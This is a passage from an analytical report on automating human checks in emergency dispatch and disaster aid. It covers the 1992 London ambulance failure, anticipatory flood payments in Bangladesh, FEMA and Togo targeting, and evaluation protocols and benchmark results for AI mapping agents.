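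Managers were in a hurry because London's response times fell far short of the national standard, and they saw the computer as the main way to improve them. They also hoped that an impartial system would end practices they disliked, such as letting stations decide which crew to send. They set a deadline of January 8, 1992, and told suppliers who questioned it that it was not negotiable. An earlier attempt to computerize the service had failed in 1990, after tests showed that the system could not handle the expected load.

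### A design that needed near-perfect data

The service missed its deadline and spent most of 1992 introducing parts of the system in different divisions. Call-takers used computers during this period, but printers still produced paper copies, and allocators could correct a vehicle's status or override a proposal. The parts were useful, but their faults were early signs of the problems that followed.

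To choose the best ambulance, the software needed the location and availability of every vehicle. An automatic system reported locations by radio, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report that they had set off, arrived or finished. Both sources were unreliable. A mistake in a formula made the software lose every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Messages failed to get through in radio black spots, and the channels clogged when crews changed shift and all logged on together. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Others forgot to press a button while dealing with a patient, or gave up after repeated failures to transmit.

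Managers blamed deliberate misuse by crews. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought any misuse would have been one cause among many. Even when crews are all trying to use a system properly, it is poorly designed if it works only when exhausted people press every button in the right order.

Small error rates matter in this kind of system because each decision relies on several vehicles' records. If each record is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, then in about 23 percent of decisions at least one of the five nearest ambulances has a wrong record. A human allocator with the same data would make similar mistakes at first, but could correct some of them after hearing on the radio, for example, that a crew had just left the hospital.

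By October 26, the developers had logged 1,513 problems with the software and fixed all but 81. The service itself classed two of the remaining problems as severe degradation of the service and another 44 as problems that would make care worse for patients. It still went ahead, without having tested the complete system under a full load.

### October 26 and 27, 1992

At seven in the morning on October 26, the service switched to the full design. It stopped using the paper records and the boxes in which allocators had tracked their vehicles, and it replaced the three divisions with a single operation for all of London. It rearranged the control room, so allocators no longer sat with the radio operators who used to tell them what crews were saying. It also decided that staff would use only the allocations the computer proposed.

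A person still formally accepted each proposal, as in stage 3. But staff no longer had the information and alternatives they would have needed to refuse one, so the control room was operating much closer to stage 5. The inquiry singled out the decision to rely on the computer's allocations alone as a high risk.

Early in the morning there were few calls, and staff could keep up with the errors. As calls increased, so did the number of vehicles whose location or status the system had wrong, and from then on each problem fed the others:

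1. The software sent two ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one because it didn't know that a nearer one was free.
2. Believing that it had fewer vehicles than it did, it took longer to find each one and proposed vehicles from further away.
3. When a crew's button presses didn't reach it, it put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the list of those waiting for attention.
4. It issued an exception message for each inconsistency, and messages that nobody dealt with produced further messages.
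5. The lists grew so fast that entries scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone had read them, and the system slowed down as they grew.
6. Patients waited longer, so callers rang again, which added to the load on too few call-takers.
7. Frustrated crews pressed fewer buttons in the right order, or took a different vehicle, which made the data worse again.

The queueing formula from earlier in the report shows why such a loop accelerates. If repeat calls raise arrivals from 10 to 11 an hour and a slower computer cuts the reviewer's pace from 12 to 11.5 an hour, these small changes raise the average wait from half an hour to two hours. In London, repeat calls kept slowing the computer, and the slower computer kept leading to more repeat calls.

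Some attempts to help made things worse. At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Managers had also told crews and controllers to keep radio conversation to a minimum. More of the data messages dispatching crews then got through, but with so little talking, nobody corrected the wrong ones. The average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at around ten minutes.

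The service's managers said that the two days had been unusually busy. The inquiry found that the service had carried fewer emergency patients on each day than the daily average for October. After allowing for people who rang again about the same incident, calls were only about 6 percent above average. The failure itself caused most of the extra demand. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, repeated the managers' explanation in Parliament that October, but admitted the following February that it was "not strictly accurate", according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates.

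An agency that tracked only call volume would have drawn the same false conclusion and might have automated more in response. Counting distinct incidents separately from calls would have shown that the public's needs had hardly changed.

According to the inquiry, the computer system ran slowly at times on these two days but on the whole did what its designers had intended, so it did not fail in a technical sense. The design was at fault because it assumed data that London could not supply and left nobody able to correct it.

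### The crash of November 4

On the afternoon of October 27, the service went back to a mixture of computer and manual work. Call-takers entered calls on the computer, which printed them out. Staff found a suitable ambulance by contacting the nearest station, then used the computer to send it the details. With extra call-takers on every shift, this ran reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after two in the morning on November 4, the system slowed down and then stopped. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory every time a vehicle was sent out and never released it, and the memory eventually ran out. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the changeover only for the full paperless system, not for the version with printers, and there was no record of anyone having tested it.

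This was a true computer failure, and it did much less harm. Staff listened to the tapes of recent calls to make sure they had lost none, then switched to paper. The crash came at a quiet hour, which helped. It was also obvious from the frozen screens that staff should stop relying on the system, whereas on October 26 the software kept producing plausible allocations from bad data. Tests for crashes are easier to write, but they would not have caught the more harmful October 26 failure.

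### The deaths attributed to the failure

Newspapers reported that the breakdown of October 26 and 27 might have led to 20 deaths, and one of the unions said that the computer had directly caused patients to die. The inquiry pointed out that only a coroner's court could determine whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991 and had not concluded in any of them that the service was to blame.

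The figure of 20 or more deaths has not been established, though many later accounts of the failure repeat it as fact. The coroners' findings don't show that the delays were harmless either. If a delay cut a patient's chance of survival from 30 percent to 20 percent, that patient was harmed, even though no court could say that the delay caused the death. Estimating that kind of harm would require comparing the outcomes of all patients on those days with outcomes on similar days. The inquiry said that even one death from delay would be too many, and that the service had often responded too slowly in earlier years as well.

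### Proving each phase before the next

The inquiry thought the principles of the automated system were sound. It proposed reaching nearly the same goal in up to four years, with each phase fully proven before the next began.

| Phase | What the computer does | Who chooses the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records calls, finds addresses and prints the details | Allocators, as before |
| 2 | Shows reliable vehicle locations and status | Allocators, using the screen |
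| 3 | Sends instructions to vehicles, and suggests ambulances on trial | Allocators, who may ignore the suggestions |
| After phase 3 has earned complete confidence | Proposes ambulances within set limits, such as 10 minutes from the incident | Call-takers |

It wanted to leave three things until last: allocation by call-takers, a single operation for all of London, and fully automated fleet management. The 1992 launch had introduced all three at once. The phases are ordered by what each depends on. Suggestions are useless without accurate locations, and the only way to learn whether locations are accurate is to have people use them while they can still notice mistakes.

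The replacement began even more modestly. In *The Golden Circle*, an account of the service's recovery, McGrath writes that staff briefly kept the failed system's call-taking part because they liked it, then went back to handwriting because printing was unreliable. The service had removed its conveyor belts, so it had to employ people to carry slips of paper across the room. The manual system also had dangers. In June 1994 Nasima Begum, an 11-year-old girl with a kidney condition, died after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. The public inquiry into her death found weak management, poorly distributed staff and almost no modern technology.

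Work on a new system started in April 1995. It handled only call-taking and finding addresses, and left the choice of ambulance entirely to people. Control-room staff tried early versions, asked for changes and were surprised to get them. This time the managers let the target date slip, and the system went into use in January and February 1996, several months late.

McGrath describes an exception to the usual advice to consult everybody. The inquiry had wanted both ambulance crews and control-room staff to feel that any new system was theirs. The technology director instead drew a "golden circle" around the 300 people in the control room and did not even tell crews when the system would start. He could do this because the first system only recorded calls, which didn't change the crews' work. Software that chose which ambulance to send would have changed it. Starting with a small step therefore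 reduced the number of people who had to trust the system.

Afterwards, the share of emergency calls reached within 14 minutes rose from an average of 74 percent in 1995 to 91 percent in the last quarter of 1996, and the share reached within 8 minutes rose from 16 to 36 percent. The computer doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the service also received more money and reorganized its control room in those years. More call-takers, without any new software, had already cut the average answering time to six seconds by February 1993. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, attribute the new system's success to a simple design, introduction in phases, thorough testing and a timetable that depended on users accepting the system.

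A successful introduction did not protect the service the next time it changed systems. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that when London tried to switch to a new commercial product in June 2011, the problems forced the control room back to paper until it could restart the 1996 system. The service then ran three live tests, in which the new software handled real emergency calls, and completed the change in March 2012. Having a working older system to return to made the 2011 failure much easier to recover from than the one in 1992. (A further outage, in 2017, raises questions about fallback that come later.)

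### Automatic aid in the Phoenix region

An agency can also remove a check without giving the decision to software. Under ordinary mutual aid, someone in the neighboring city has to agree to each request. Cities with automatic aid agree once, in advance, that the dispatch center will send the closest suitable unit whichever city owns it, so no fire chief has to approve individual requests. The fire departments around Phoenix, Arizona, have worked this way for decades.

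Suppose a house near a city boundary is 7 minutes from its own city's fire engine and 3 minutes from the neighboring city's. If getting the neighboring chief's approval takes 2 minutes, the closer engine arrives in 5 minutes instead of 3. The approval would add little, since chiefs know that refusing would mean leaving a house to burn with an engine close by.

The departments had to standardize a lot before they could do without that approval. A dispatcher needs to see every city's units on one system and be able to trust their reported locations, which is what London lacked. Crews from different cities need the same radio procedures and command system because they may meet for the first time inside a burning building. They also need comparable training, equipment and crew sizes, since an engine with two firefighters can't do the work of one with four. Once these things are the same everywhere,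 dispatchers know what the closest engine can do, so a rule for sending it can replace a person's judgment.

The agreement settles the conflict of interest between cities in advance but doesn't remove it. A city could still close a station and let its neighbors' crews cover the gap. Common staffing standards limit this, and a city can withdraw if it lends far more than it borrows. As in the two-ambulance example, sending a neighbor's engine across the boundary leaves its own district uncovered, so a fair measure of the benefit has to include calls in the lending city while its engine was away.

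This automation is very limited compared with London's 1992 plan. It removes one approval that was no longer worth keeping, and everyone can state the rule it follows. People still take the calls and listen to the radio, so someone can notice when an engine shown as free on the screen is stuck behind a train.

By the same test, a drone carrying a defibrillator could be a good candidate for launching without anyone's approval. If an alert like those in the Copenhagen trial launched a drone instead of an ambulance, a false alert would not tie up an ambulance, and the defibrillator would not be delayed by a skeptical dispatcher when the alert was true. The case for automatic launch would be weaker where drones are scarce, since a drone out on a false alert can't answer a true one, or where the flight endangers people below. Someone at the scene also still has to be willing to pick up the defibrillator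 and use it.

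## Releasing aid and money by rules agreed in advance

The fire departments around Phoenix agreed in advance that the closest engine responds to a call, so no chief has to approve each dispatch. Humanitarian agencies now release some of their money in a similar way. They choose a measure, such as the forecast flow of a river, and set a threshold. They write down what each agency will do if the forecast passes the threshold, and a donor sets the funds aside. When that happens, the money goes out and the agencies follow the plan. People still use their judgment, but months earlier, when they can argue about the threshold while no flood is approaching.

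Aid workers call this anticipatory action, and they call the measurement and its threshold the trigger. ReliefWeb's *Guidance* (2025) defines anticipatory action as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to reduce its effects, ideally with triggers and funding already in place. The Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanism in 2026* (2026) counts 24 such plans active in Bangladesh alone, covering eight hazards.

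### From a river forecast to a payment

In 2020 the United Nations tried the method along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* describes a plan that covered five vulnerable districts and set the triggers, actions and finance together. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the heads of the UN agencies in the country endorsed the plan on June 25. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, who is in charge of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), pre-approved it the next day.

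*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the cash payments the World Food Programme (WFP) made under this plan.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 | Forecasters see a chance above 50% that the river will exceed 100,000 cubic meters a second for three days running, ten days ahead | CERF releases money and the agencies prepare |
| From July 4 | WFP staff telephone households on existing lists | Households confirm their details |
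| July 11 | The government's forecast center predicts a water level 0.85 meters above the danger mark | WFP commits to paying |
| July 14 | WFP sends the first payments, to more than half the recipients | Families can buy food or move livestock |
| July 17 | Predicted peak at the gauging station | |

Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund first reached people 100 days after the peak.

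The telephone calls were the weak point. WFP aimed to pay 40,000 households and reached 38,000, but paid only 23,434. To save time, it had hired a single mobile-money company, bKash, and could not pay people whose accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly reported. About four in ten targeted households therefore got nothing, although they were on the same lists as their neighbors. Most of these payments were wrongly blocked, and no reviewer had made a decision on any of them.

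Registering people before the season starts leaves more time to correct an account number. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025), agencies had registered 500,000 households before the July 2024 flood, and the activation for that flood reached 478,140 people.

People still have to approve the plan, read the forecast and declare that it has met the trigger. CERF initially endorses the plan for two years, so the rule has to come back for review. The *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, covers river floods in Bangladesh. In OCHA's plan for cyclones, the trigger will "automatically enable" the agreed actions, while a monitoring team watches the forecasts and sends partners a standard notice. The team compares a number with a threshold and doesn't decide whether a particular cyclone deserves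 the money.

Even a prompt confirmation can come too late. On April 28, 2026, a working group in Bangladesh confirmed that rising water at one river station had met the trigger for flash floods. WFP reports that the water there had already passed the danger level, which meant crop fields were under water. Cash could still help the farmers buy food, but it probably could not save those crops.

### False alarms and misses

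A trigger can fail by releasing money for a flood that doesn't come (a false alarm) or by holding it back when one does (a miss). Suppose a forecaster gives the following chances of a severe flood in each of ten seasons. The figures are invented.

| Forecast chance | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flood? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

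The agency can choose how high the chance must be before it pays.

| Threshold | Payments | False alarms | Misses | Total harm if a miss is three times as bad | Total harm if a false alarm is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 30 percent removes both misses and adds two false alarms. No threshold removes all the errors, because the season with a 65 percent chance of flooding stayed dry and the season with a 35 percent chance flooded. Only a better forecast could remove them all. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm B, the agency should pay when the chance of a flood exceeds F/(F + B). This threshold is 25 percent if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and 75 percent if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss.

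The harm of a false alarm depends on what the agency releases. As Pople and colleagues point out, cash sent before a flood that never arrives still goes to poor families, who mostly spend it on food. An unnecessary evacuation has no such benefit and may make people ignore the next warning. Sending cash on a false alarm can still do harm if the fund can pay only once a season, because a payment in June then leaves no money for a flood in August.

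Using two triggers reduces the harm from false alarms. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* explains that planners used a European flood model for the first trigger because no other openly available model could make the forecast they needed ten days ahead. A forecast that early is less certain, but a false alarm at that stage mainly wastes preparation. WFP committed the cash only after the second forecast, made closer to the expected flood.

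Choosing the threshold from past floods is harder than the invented table suggests. The Bangladesh plan aimed at floods that occur about once in five years, so a 20-year record contains about four of them. A trigger that misses half of all such floods would still catch all four one time in 16. So an agency that tests its rule on 20 years of data and finds no misses can't be confident that misses are rare.

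### Whether early money helps

Pople and colleagues used the households that WFP couldn't pay in 2020 as a comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, surveyors telephoned 6,803 paid households and 2,235 unpaid ones. In 80 percent of the unpaid households, the children had eaten at least three meals the day before, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among paid households. Unpaid households rated their satisfaction with life at only 2 on a ten-point scale, and paid households rated theirs about 0.4 points higher. Seventeen percent of unpaid households had moved their livestock before the flood, and paid households were about 4 percentage points more likely to have done so.

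In a smaller survey five months after the payments, 29 percent of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Paid households were 62 percent less likely to report this. By the time of this survey, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, though adults in the paid households were eating better.

This was not a randomized experiment. People who keep a bKash account working may also be better at coping with floods, and the paid group had slightly more schooling. The main welfare results held when the researchers looked only at respondents with no schooling, but the results on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. The study also compared cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

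In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum early or later. In Nepal in 2022, the early group received about $115 starting two days after the flood's peak, and the later group about six weeks after it. In Bangladesh in 2024, the early group received about $41 two days before the peak, and the later group about a month after it.

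Before the later group got its money, the early group scored 1.1 points (2.4 percent) higher on a measure of diet, though this difference was borderline significant. It scored 6.8 percent lower on an index of desperate steps such as skipping meals. Its symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Once both groups had their money, the differences largely disappeared.

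Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain, because the early group was better off for some weeks and no worse off afterwards. In Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, Alex Humphrey and Jon Kurtz of the aid organization Mercy Corps describe the same result as earlier aid rather than a different kind of aid, and ask whether the relief is worth the cost of arranging it. Both descriptions fit the data. Since the payments were equal, an agency has to weigh a month of less hunger against the cost of forecasts, registration and false alarms. That cost may be low. According to a UN report cited by Pople and colleagues, the 2020 payments had half the operational cost of the 2019 response.

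The trial does not capture one advantage of waiting until after a flood, when staff can see which villages are under water instead of relying on a prediction. Christian and colleagues chose the households in both groups beforehand, so neither group benefited from that later information. The Nepal results also concern fast relief more than anticipation, because the river had already peaked.

Larger payments before more destructive events might help families prepare as well as bring relief sooner. Humphrey and Kurtz give the example of northeast Nigeria, where $400 allowed families to strengthen their shelters before a flood. CGIAR's randomized study there, *Acting before disaster strikes*, found that households that received cash before the flood took more preventive steps and invested more in productive assets than those that received it afterwards.

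The results from Mongolia are less clear. Mogge, Roeckert and Krähnert's *Impacts of anticipatory cash transfers in the context of weather disasters* found no overall effect on the livestock, income or consumption of herders who received cash during an extreme winter. The version published in 2025, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*, reports large gains about seven months later for herders who had started with smaller herds. A benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect across the whole trial, although a fixed sum plausibly matters most to those with the fewest animals.

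### When the trigger misses the harm

Triggers don't measure suffering directly, and the gap between what they measure and the harm that occurs is called basis risk. In Niger, for example, a pilot program pays when a satellite-based index of the water available to crops falls 10 percent below its long-term median. According to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*, this allows aid to start three to five months earlier than usual. But the index would not register locusts eating a well-watered crop. The Jamuna plan also had basis risk, because it used one gauging station for villages whose floods peaked anywhere from mid-July to early August.

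In 2016, an insurance model greatly underestimated the effects of a drought in Malawi. The government had paid about $4.7 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union. Drought ruined much of the maize harvest, the president declared a national disaster in April, and more than six million people needed food aid. But the insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected only about 21,000 people, too few for a payout.

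An investigation traced much of the error to the model's assumption that farmers had planted a slow-growing variety of maize. Many had switched to a faster-growing one, which needed water at a different time, as people in Malawi's villages already knew. With the assumption corrected, the rainfall data justified a payment, and the insurer agreed in November to pay about $8 million.

The World Bank's pandemic facility had a different fault: its rules prevented a bond payment in one outbreak and delayed payment in another. The Bank set up the facility in 2017, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, and funded part of it by selling bonds. Investors earned interest but would lose some of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. When Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 onward, the bonds paid nothing, because the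 rules also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19, the rules required a twelve-week wait, minimum numbers of cases and deaths, and a continuing rise in cases. The facility released about $196 million in April 2020, well over a month after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic.

Critics argued that money for containing an outbreak does the most good before the outbreak spreads, when these conditions were least likely to be met. Defenders replied that investors needed objective conditions and that looser ones would have made the insurance more expensive. Both points are reasonable, but together they suggest that bonds were a poor way to pay for an early response. The Bank let the facility close and did not replace it.

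Each arrangement left some room for human judgment. In Malawi, the insurer could revise its model after a dispute, which corrected the result, but only seven months after the declaration of disaster. The pandemic facility had a separate pool of cash that officials could release at their discretion, and they sent about $60 million of it to fight Ebola in Congo while the bonds paid nothing. Officials could release this cash sooner because they didn't have to reopen a contract with investors.

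Overrides that stop a payment need more caution. Red Cross plans can include a stop mechanism, a rule that halts preparations if a later forecast shows that the danger has passed. If an official could halt a payment for any reason, the trigger would only be a recommendation, and the delays the plan was meant to remove could return. It makes sense to let people add money freely when a trigger misses a disaster, but to require anyone who wants to withhold money to give a written reason by a short deadline.

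### FEMA's eligibility rules

FEMA also checks a household's claim against rules written long before the disaster. Its software can decide straightforward claims and passes others to a caseworker. Unlike a trigger, which determines whether a disaster has happened, these rules determine whether a particular family qualifies.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, FEMA paid quickly and checked too little. It verified the identity of people who applied online, but at first it did not do so for most people who applied by telephone. In 2006 GAO examined a random sample of 250 payments and estimated that about 16 percent of the money, or $1 billion, had gone out on invalid registrations. Allowing for sampling error, the amount could have been between $600 million and $1.4 billion. Some applicants had used other people's Social Security numbers or claimed damage at addresses where they had never lived.

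GAO called these payments improper and potentially fraudulent, which is not the same as proven fraud. Because GAO sampled only payments, it could not find families that FEMA had wrongly refused. This matters for automation because an agency that audits only its payments will see its record improve whenever it makes the rules stricter, however many eligible families it shuts out. The agency also needs to audit a sample of refusals.

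Many families in Puerto Rico were in this position after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Homes there often pass from parents to children without a formal deed. Because FEMA pays only owners for repairs, it refused tens of thousands of applicants who could not prove ownership to its satisfaction. This is basis risk at the level of a single household, because the rule tested for paperwork when the legal requirement was ownership. Automating the rule would have sped up the refusals without correcting them. In 2021 FEMA began accepting a wider range of documents and, as a last resort, the applicant's own signed statement.

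The wording of a refusal can also exclude people. GAO reported in 2020 that survivors often misunderstood letters telling them they were ineligible. Some took a request for a missing document as a final refusal and gave up, although they could have sent the document or appealed. Software that sends refusals within minutes should at least name any missing document.

### Choosing households by phone records in Togo

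FEMA can check claims against existing records, but Togo's government had no register of household incomes when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. It began paying informal workers through mobile phones, and then needed a way to find the poorest people in rural areas. Pople and colleagues mention the method it used to find them as an option for places without a social register.

*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes that method. The researchers used satellite images and survey data to identify the 100 poorest rural districts. They then surveyed several thousand people by telephone about their spending and trained a model to predict it from phone records, such as patterns of calls and texts. People in the chosen districts could apply from a basic phone, and those whose predicted spending was below $1.25 a day received money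 without a visit or an interview.

The main measure of success was the exclusion error, the share of the poorest people whom the program missed. When the number of payments is fixed, paying people who aren't among the poorest leaves fewer payments for those who are. Suppose a program can pay 300 households in a village. If 150 payments go to households outside the poorest 300, then 150 of the poorest get nothing. This can happen even if no applicant lies, so fraud checks can't fix it.

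The phone method made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic alternatives that the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. But Aiken and colleagues estimate that it made 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a full social register, which Togo did not have, would have made. Phone records were therefore a sensible choice for a country that had to act within weeks, but they do not justify putting off building a register.

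The calculation also can't help people who are unable to apply. Applicants needed a voter card and access to a phone, and the poorest people are probably the least likely to have both. A village office that takes applications in person would reach some of them, but staff would again have to check those cases.

Aiken and several of the same researchers later evaluated the Togo payments in a randomized study. They surveyed people by telephone and found that the money had improved food security and mental health, but the improvement did not show up when they estimated the same people's living standards from phone records. A model that can't detect that a family has become better off may also miss the sudden losses that emergency aid depends on noticing, such as the loss of a family's livestock in a flood.

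## What evidence justifies removing a check

Togo could defend using phone records to choose households because researchers had estimated how many poor people each available method would miss. An agency that wants to remove a human check needs a similar comparison of outcomes with and without it. Neither a high accuracy score nor a year without complaints provides that comparison.

Removing a check requires evidence that, for a particular class of request and under stated conditions, outcomes without the check will be worse by at most a stated margin for any affected group. For bottled water, a state might claim that releasing water to shelters without a reviewer will add at most one wrong delivery per 100 requests, overall and in every county and language group, as long as the warehouse is more than 40 percent full and its stock count is less than two hours old.

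The baseline is the reviewer's actual work, including mistakes and delays, so the state has to measure its reviewers as well as its software. It should also measure what happens to people, such as whether a shelter ran out of water, and not treat the software's agreement with the reviewer as an outcome.

Removing a check calls for this much proof even though nobody had to prove that the check worked before adding it. Secretary Noem's $100,000 rule, for example, took only a memo. One reason for the difference is that a software error affects the whole class of requests until somebody notices, while a reviewer's error affects only the requests that reviewer handles. But if a queue is already causing visible harm, keeping the check is also risky, and an agency can reasonably accept weaker evidence for removing it.

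### A readiness protocol from satellite mapping

*Trust Before Autonomy* proposes five stages of testing for AI agents that find and analyze satellite images of a disaster to produce information such as a map of flooded streets.

| Stage | Setting | What evaluators measure | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Benchmark | Prepared tasks, including some with no possible answer | Accuracy, consistency across repeated runs, declining when it should, calibration, cost per correct answer | Consistency and declining meet the user's threshold |
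| R2. Replay | Past emergencies | Agreement with the maps analysts delivered, whether rerunning the cited evidence gives the same result, time taken | Errors stay within the service's usual tolerance |
| R3. Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals, analysts' time saved | Results hold up across types of disaster |
| R4. Supervised | Output goes through normal quality control | Rejections and the effort of correction | Few rejections over a set period |
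| R5. Conditional | Low-consequence tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift | The service withdraws the agent if performance drifts |

The emergency service chooses the pass marks, and an agent that fails a stage loses a level of autonomy. The order of the stages makes sense because the early tests are cheap and can't hurt anyone. But the protocol includes no comparison of outcomes with and without quality control. An agent moves from R4 to R5 when inspectors reject little of its work, which could mean that the work is good or that the inspectors have stopped looking closely.

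The paper also reviews twelve benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for agents that work with satellite images and maps. Only one repeats its runs, three include unanswerable tasks, and none measures calibration. Without calibrated estimates of error, an agency can't apply the referral rule described earlier. The nine benchmarks without unanswerable tasks give no credit for declining to answer, so an agent scores no worse by guessing.

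Finishing a task was a poor sign of doing it correctly. On 2,000 queries, a system built on GPT-4o completed 79.7 percent of the tasks but got only 25.4 percent of its individual tool calls right. In DORA, a benchmark of 515 tasks drawn from 45 disasters, the best agent answered 53.7 percent correctly. An expert's steps, run with the same tools, gave the right answer 80.5 percent of the time, so some of the failures come from the tools. The expert's steps beat the best of five agents by 7 percentage points on tasks that took two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on tasks that took eleven or more. Handling a generator request from the first phone call to delivery would also take many steps.

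Accuracy did not reliably predict whether an agent would recognize an impossible task. In one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks declined only 17 percent of the unsolvable ones, while another, o4-mini, declined 90 percent but also turned down about 23 percent of the solvable tasks. With 8 to 11 models in each comparison, the review could easily have missed a moderate link between the two abilities. The paper argues that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths. That ordering is reasonable for maps, but a delay of minutes can be fatal for a patient in cardiac arrest.

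Letting an agent try again did not make its answers more trustworthy. After two rounds of revision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 64.5 percent of the questions in one benchmark correctly, up from 40.0 percent, but it also answered 26.0 percent incorrectly, up from 15.7 percent. About seven in ten of the answers it gave were right, both before and after revision.

*Trust Before Autonomy* concludes that current evidence justifies only assistive roles, such as finding images or drafting a map for an analyst to edit. No agent had formally passed even R1, and nobody had published a replay or shadow study of an agent. The review covers only a selection of benchmarks and reports their published results without rerunning them. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the accuracy figures will soon be out of date. The finding that benchmarks rarely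 test consistency or calibration doesn't depend on how strong the models are. The paper offers a useful set of tests for software that sends ambulances or pays households, but no direct evidence of how well such software performs.

### Running the same request several times

To measure how much a language-model agent's answers vary between runs, evaluators run each task n times, count the c correct runs, and calculate

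C(c,k)/C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result estimates the chance that k separate runs would all be correct. Suppose an agent is right in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them avoid the wrong one, so for k = 3 the estimate is 4/10, or 0.4. Its ordinary accuracy on that task is 0.8.

Averaging this measure over many tasks distinguishes between agents that have the same accuracy. One agent might get each request right in four runs out of five, for an average of 0.4. Another might get 80 percent of requests right every time and the rest wrong every time, for an average of 0.8. The second is much easier to manage. If its failures all involve hospitals with unusual voltages, for example, the agency can send those requests to a person. The agency can't pick out random failures this way, and a county refused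 by the first agent can resubmit the form until it is approved.

### Why replay misleads

Replaying past requests through software is a good way to reject bad software before it can hurt anyone. It is much less useful for showing that software is good enough to act alone, partly because past human decisions were sometimes wrong. Suppose reviewers were right on 90 percent of past requests and the software is right on 95 percent, with unrelated mistakes. The two will agree on only 86 percent of requests, and the software will be right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Software that copied the reviewers exactly, including their mistakes, would agree with them on 100 percent of requests but be right on only 90 percent.

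An agency can get better evidence by asking experienced people to judge a sample of past requests without telling them which answer came from the software. They should see only what was known at the time, or hindsight will make some decisions look worse than they were. Even this method fails where the records give no reason for a refusal, as in much of Bateman's Hawaii data.

Replay also can't show what would have happened if reviewers had released a request they refused. Suppose reviewers released 800 of 1,000 requests, and software would have released 780 of those plus 70 that the reviewers refused. If follow-up shows that 8 of the 780 were mistakes, the software would have made between 8 and 78 wrong releases, depending on how many of the 70 refusals were justified. That is 0.9 to 9.2 percent of its 850 releases, and replaying the same records again won't narrow the range. Phoning a sample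 of the refused counties might, if the agency does it while people still remember whether they needed the generator.

Replaying past requests through the software can also mislead, because each allocation changes what is left for later requests. For example, a state might have one generator at noon. In the record, a reviewer sent it to a clinic at one o'clock and had nothing for a shelter at two. If the software would have kept the generator at one, it should still have it for the shelter, but a replay that reads the stock from the record will show an empty warehouse. Dai and colleagues treat this dependence over time as a defining feature of operational decisions.

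A simulation can keep track of the stock the software would have left, but someone has to guess what the clinic would have done without the generator. It might have rented one or moved its patients to the shelter. The longer the simulation runs, the more its result depends on such guesses. Satellite mapping mostly avoids this problem because a different map doesn't change the flood. R2 is therefore a stronger test for mapping agents than for software that allocates generators.

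A replay should test the system on whole disasters that the developers did not use to build it. If they build it with half the requests from a hurricane and test it on the other half, the same counties will be asking for the same equipment in both halves, and the test will be too easy.

### Shadow running and supervised use

In a British study of breast screening, software passed a replay of past cases but needed adjusting when researchers ran it on live ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system on mammograms of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. The system flagged 54.1 percent of the cancers that doctors found at that screening or over the following 39 months, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3 percent of women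 without cancer, compared with 95.2 percent for the reader. That 0.9-point difference was within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

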